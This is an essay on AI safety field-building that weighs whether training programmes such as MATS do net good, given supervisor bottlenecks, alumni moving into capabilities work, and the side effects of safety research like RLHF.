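Much of the recent interest in AI safety probably comes from outside the field. Kidd (2025, *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*) passed on a report that BlueDot's applications were growing 4.7-fold a year. The number of researchers grows by a quarter a year, so their recruiting could produce such an increase only if each of them brought in far more people every year than the year before. News about AI and donor-funded public communication are likelier causes. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth since 2017 to general excitement about language models, though it thinks deliberate recruiting also mattered a great deal. Bergal has noticed that people more often came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and now more often encounter the subject directly.

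Turning applicants into working researchers depends heavily on people already in the field, who supervise them, recommend them to employers and start organisations that hire them. Donors can fund more training places quickly, but experienced supervisors take years to develop.

A simple version of the stock equation shows how this could limit growth. Suppose people need five years in the field before they can supervise, and each supervisor can manage three others. At least a quarter of the field must then have five years' experience. If 8.5% of people leave each year, the field can sustain growth of at most about 21% a year, however many people apply. If 17% leave, the limit falls to about 10%. If each supervisor can manage four others, the limits rise to about 26% and 15%.

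Based on these illustrative numbers, keeping researchers until they can supervise seems to matter more than attracting more applicants. The limits also depend on everyone entering as a beginner. Bergal would like more programmes for mid-career professionals, some of whom already know how to manage research. Hiring them would let the field grow faster, without waiting for past fellows to become senior, provided they could learn enough about alignment to judge the work they supervised.

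## Estimates of whether losses to capabilities work outweigh the gains

Training more alignment researchers could make AI more dangerous if enough of them end up making it more capable. The break-even ratio is how many people would have to move into capabilities work to cancel the good done by one added safety researcher. If the ratio is 10, a programme that sends one graduate into safety and nine into capabilities does slightly more good than harm.

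Every estimate of this ratio is a judgement, because nobody has measured how much one alignment or capabilities researcher changes the risk from AI. Most of the people who offer numbers have worked on training programmes. A commenter on the essay *A note about differential technological development* pointed out that people can argue either way about whether their own work is good on balance, and will want to conclude that it is.

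In 2023 Kidd argued in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* that one more median MATS fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers. He thought that most capabilities researchers did work of little consequence, such as image generation, and that safety had more easy discoveries left. The same year, an organiser of student safety groups put the ratio at "maybe >10:1, not sure" in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*. In 2026 someone from MATS, commenting on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, raised the figure to closer to 100 without explaining why, but said 10 was still reasonable.

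MATS's long-term career data show eight alumni in safety roles for each one in a capabilities role. If a safety researcher does an amount of good g, and a move into capabilities does an amount of harm h, the net effect of those nine people is:

8g − h

This is negative only if h is more than eight times g, meaning that one move into capabilities work does over eight times as much harm as one safety researcher does good. The break-even ratio would then be below one-eighth, at least 40 times lower than Kidd's 2023 estimate.

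| Break-even ratio | Harm from one move, if one safety researcher does 1 unit of good | Share of the gain cancelled at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 0.125 | 8 | 100% |

Errors in the alumni data matter less than errors in the break-even ratio. If the true figure were four safety roles to one capabilities role, each move to capabilities work would still have to do four times as much harm as a safety researcher does good to cancel the gains. But critics have challenged the calculation's assumptions that the people who leave do average harm, that the programme caused all nine careers, and that the eight who stay do no harm themselves.

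### The neglectedness argument

An extra person usually matters more in a small field than in a large one. A commenter on Bergal's essay illustrated this with invented numbers. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and MATS adds 500 to each, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio of capabilities to safety workers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter considered an even split of graduates very pessimistic.

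Whether the better ratio means a lower risk depends on what kind of work safety requires. Suppose building AGI takes 100,000 person-years of capabilities work. The original 10,000 capabilities researchers finish in ten years, and the 1,000 safety researchers do 10,000 person-years of work in that time. With 500 more people on each side, AGI arrives after about 9.5 years, but the safety researchers have done about 14,300 person-years of work. If all that matters is the amount of safety work done before AGI arrives, adding these people lowers the risk.

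In this model, one more capabilities researcher brings AGI forward by about nine hours, which removes roughly one person-year from the combined work of the 1,000 safety researchers. One more safety researcher adds ten person-years, so the break-even ratio is ten added capabilities researchers for each added safety researcher, the same as the ratio between the two workforces. In the discussion of the student organiser's post, one participant suggested a similar rule, that a programme should at least not worsen the existing ratio, and guessed that there were about 20 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher.

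Suppose that safety also depends on a series of steps that takes 9.8 years, however many people work on it, because each step needs the results of the one before. With the original workforces, researchers complete the series just before AGI arrives. With 500 more people on each side, AGI arrives about three months before they finish, even though the ratio has improved.

*A note about differential technological development* uses a similar example, in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided into five-year pieces that many people work on at once, and the other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish those four pieces. The essay therefore rejects the common defence that a project is good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities.

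The exact lengths matter a great deal, though. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS's central estimate for AGI is about 2033. If that is right, any problem that needs 25 years of sequential work will not be solved in time, whatever training programmes do, unless AI systems can speed it up. A small change in timing matters only for work that would otherwise finish just before AGI arrives, and nobody knows how much alignment research is like that.

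Others doubt that the arrival date matters so much. One respondent to *A note about differential technological development* gave more weight to the time between people understanding roughly how to build AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence. The respondent guessed that each doubling of this period could be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future, and thought that keeping deployed AI systems close to the limit of what is technically possible might help. On that view, some capabilities work could be useful. Two people could therefore agree about how much a researcher hastens AI and still disagree about the harm.

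### A few people who could outweigh the rest

Kidd's estimate and the 2026 comment both compare median researchers. A programme's total effect depends on the average, and a few extreme cases can make the average very different from the median.

If a programme has 800 alumni in safety and 100 in capabilities, a break-even ratio of 100 means that the capabilities alumni together cancel the good done by one safety researcher. But if one of those 100 founds a company that speeds up AI enough to cancel the work of the other 799 safety researchers, the programme has done no net good. That founder would have to do as much harm as about 80,000 median capabilities researchers, or 4,000 to 8,000 at Kidd's earlier ratios of 5 to 10. OpenAI alone employs thousands of people, so it seems possible for the founder of a leading company to do as much harm as the lower figures require.

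In the discussion of Bergal's essay, a critic argued that this had already happened. The critic wrote that, on a loose reading, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of efforts to recruit people to work on existential risk. If those companies count, recruitment "has probably been strongly net negative to date", though the critic was unsure whether they should. The student organiser similarly worried that writing and recruitment about alignment had perhaps sped up capabilities more than alignment.

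Oliver Habryka thought the critic's conclusion was plausible but not obvious. He argued that if recruitment is blamed for the companies, it should also be credited with equally indirect benefits. People concerned about AI risk now have a long public record of taking the problem seriously for altruistic reasons, and they are one of the few communities others turn to when deciding what to do about AI. He thought this might outweigh the harm the companies did by speeding up AI.

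Bergal broadly agreed with Habryka but was more optimistic. She doubted the world would have gained much useful time without the companies, and expected it would have faced the same risks with less understanding. She also argued that recruitment will speed up AI much less in future than it may have in the past, because so much money and interest now flow into AI for other reasons.

Bergal's second point is more useful for judging a fellowship today. When few people took AGI seriously, persuading one talented person that it was possible could lead to a new company. By 2026 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure, so one more founder would make less difference. The risk remains, though. Mechanize came out of an organisation that donors had funded partly because they worried about AI risk, although Mechanize's founders were not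 fellowship-trained alignment researchers.

The gains are uneven too. Hobbhahn's time at MATS led to Apollo, so his fellowship produced much more than one researcher's work. A fair comparison would include the best results in safety as well as the worst in capabilities, but there are too few examples of either to estimate an average. The companies were also founded before fellowships like MATS existed.

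Habryka thought that averaging over all recruitment hides a more important difference between programmes, some of which he considered predictably very good and others predictably very bad. As a short test, he distinguished programmes that mostly send people where incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power from those that put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. He said that no short description could fully capture the distinction.

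Habryka's test would divide MATS alumni differently from the main-aim test. An alignment researcher at Anthropic has a job aimed at safety, but works for a company whose income depends on more powerful models. Habryka's test would count against a programme that sends most of its graduates there, even if none of them works on pretraining. The test is useful because a funder can apply it before giving any money. Its weakness is that it measures the pressures on people instead of what they do, and some people resist those pressures.

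### What graduates would have done otherwise

The 8-to-1 ratio is based on where people work, so it doesn't measure a programme's effect, which is the difference between their careers and the ones they would have had without it.

Kidd argued in 2023 that most MATS fellows would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. The median fellow was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. *There should be more AI safety orgs* supports this from an employer's side, reporting that many applicants for safety jobs could join companies such as Google or Meta, or already work at one and want to leave.

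An alumnus who would have joined a capabilities team anyway is not a loss the programme caused, while diverting someone from such a team gives safety one more researcher and capabilities one fewer. If two of the eight safety researchers would otherwise have gone into capabilities, and the ninth alumnus would have gone there regardless, the programme has reduced the number of capabilities researchers by two. In that case, the more harm the average capabilities researcher does, the better the programme looks.

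But someone with a background in machine learning wouldn't necessarily have worked on frontier models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Bergal that he had expected to go into finance. He nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street, then decided to spend a year on safety internships. His choice added a safety researcher without removing one from capabilities work. If he had later moved to a pretraining team, his introduction to AI safety would have been partly responsible.

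Kidd has also suggested that MATS should be compared with a junior researcher who applies for a grant, moves to a research hub and hopes to find a mentor. If most fellows would have done that without MATS, the program mainly makes existing safety researchers better and adds fewer careers in safety, though it may also have kept some people from giving up.

As a pessimistic case, suppose a programme made the difference for only one in ten of its safety researchers, the proportion 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot's courses, but that all its alumni in capabilities work are there because of it. The programme then adds only 0.8 of a safety researcher for each person it adds to capabilities, so it does net harm if the break-even ratio is below 1.25. Kidd's lowest estimate of the ratio is four times that threshold, a much smaller margin than in the original calculation.

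The number of safety jobs also affects where people go. In the discussion of *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, one participant guessed that university safety groups produced about 20 safety researchers for each capabilities researcher, but added, "I don't really trust my numbers though". Another would have been surprised if the ratio were even 10 to 1. A third knew people from safety recruitment programmes other than the recent university groups who had ended up working on capabilities because they couldn't or wouldn't find safety jobs. Others had heard of graduates applying for both kinds of job, and of MATS fellows joking that they would have to work on capabilities if there were no safety jobs for them.

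These anecdotes don't establish a rate, but they suggest that funding more safety posts would be a cheap way to reduce the harm. A graduate who takes a capabilities job only because she can't find a safety job would have stayed if someone had funded one. Training more people without adding posts increases the harm, and could push the ratio below 8 to 1 even if later graduates are as committed as earlier ones.

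### Harm from safety research itself

People who stay in safety can speed up AI too. If each of the eight safety alumni incidentally advances capabilities an eighth as much as a capabilities researcher does, together they do as much harm as the one who left.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He expected safety research to account for only a small part of capabilities progress in general, because few people do it, they are not trying to speed AI up, and each extra person working on the same problem at the same time adds less.

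A critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, mostly because of RLHF. That would be a 2–5% increase on the critic's figure of $200–500 billion for total AI investment in 2023. Christiano replied that such an increase might bring AGI one or two weeks closer, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the $10 billion would hasten AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment, since more of it would go directly towards building AGI. That would raise Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten weeks.

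Christiano and the critic also disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought OpenAI could have had similar success by training ChatGPT on good example conversations, and that John Schulman's team there would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. The critic pointed to an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which reportedly had not gone through RLHF and behaved too badly to be a viable product. But the report that it had not gone through RLHF rested on an outsider's guess.

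Even a delay of a few weeks adds up because it affects everyone in the field. If 600 people work on technical safety, a ten-week delay loses about 115 person-years of research, and a one-week delay loses about 12. An alignment method could easily make up for that if it works on much more capable systems, but the loss would be hard to justify for a method that only makes current products easier to sell.

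Capabilities progress also brings gains that offset some of the lost time. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that public exposure to AI had helped the safety field grow, and that research on controlling AI systems could not have happened with weaker models. He thought the field before ChatGPT was too small to have done much with an extra year or two. This point is reasonable for 2022 but weakens as the field grows, because each week of delay now gives more researchers time to work.

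Another commenter on Bergal's essay thought the usual count of capabilities researchers was too narrow. The commenter argued that making today's models reliable encourages companies to deploy more powerful ones, so alignment methods that will fail on far more capable systems may do mostly harm. The commenter feared that companies would always deploy AI slightly more powerful than their safety methods could handle. If half of the eight safety alumni were doing this kind of work, and it was as harmful as capabilities work, the ratio of safety to capabilities alumni would be four to five instead of eight to one. There would still be a net gain if one safety researcher offset five capabilities researchers, but not if one offset only one.

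In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen makes a similar case against safety research inside AI companies. Methods for inspecting and aligning models can help engineers turn them into products, and a researcher who studies a dangerous capability may give colleagues ideas for building it. One reader objected that this implies the world is better off if AI companies invest less in safety, and wanted much stronger arguments before accepting that. The reader also thought Ellen had overlooked benefits such as access to the newest models and the chance to influence colleagues.

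Whether a result carries over to later models therefore affects the harm as well as the benefit. A result that helps only with today's models still speeds up AI now, and is less likely to make up for it.

### Safety-minded people in capabilities teams

Some people think an alumnus on a capabilities team does less harm than another engineer would, or even does some good. The commenter who gave the neglectedness example suggested that capabilities researchers who know about AI safety may be more likely to switch to safety when new evidence appears. But they could use what they learned from safety research to build more capable systems. The commenter guessed the benefit was slightly larger than the harm.

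There are a few examples of the good effect, such as the MATS alumnus who returned to safety from a capabilities team and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. But nobody has compared capabilities researchers who had safety training with similar colleagues who had none, so it is unclear whether the training made either outcome more likely.

In *Agrippa's Shortform*, Agrippa accepted that concerned people inside AI companies seemed useful, but found it hard to imagine what such a person could have done at the Manhattan Project to reduce the risk of nuclear war. This is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on good intentions alone, but the comparison is imperfect because AI companies compete for staff who can quit, speak publicly and work for a rival, whereas the Manhattan Project operated under wartime secrecy.

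The harm also depends on whom the company would otherwise have hired. If an alumna takes a pretraining job that an equally good engineer would have filled, she adds almost nothing to capabilities, and even slight influence over her colleagues could make the move worthwhile. If she is much better than the next candidate, the company gains the difference. MATS accepts few applicants and chooses them partly for their technical skills, so its alumni may well be better than the next candidate, and may also be better than the median capabilities researcher on whom Kidd based his estimate.
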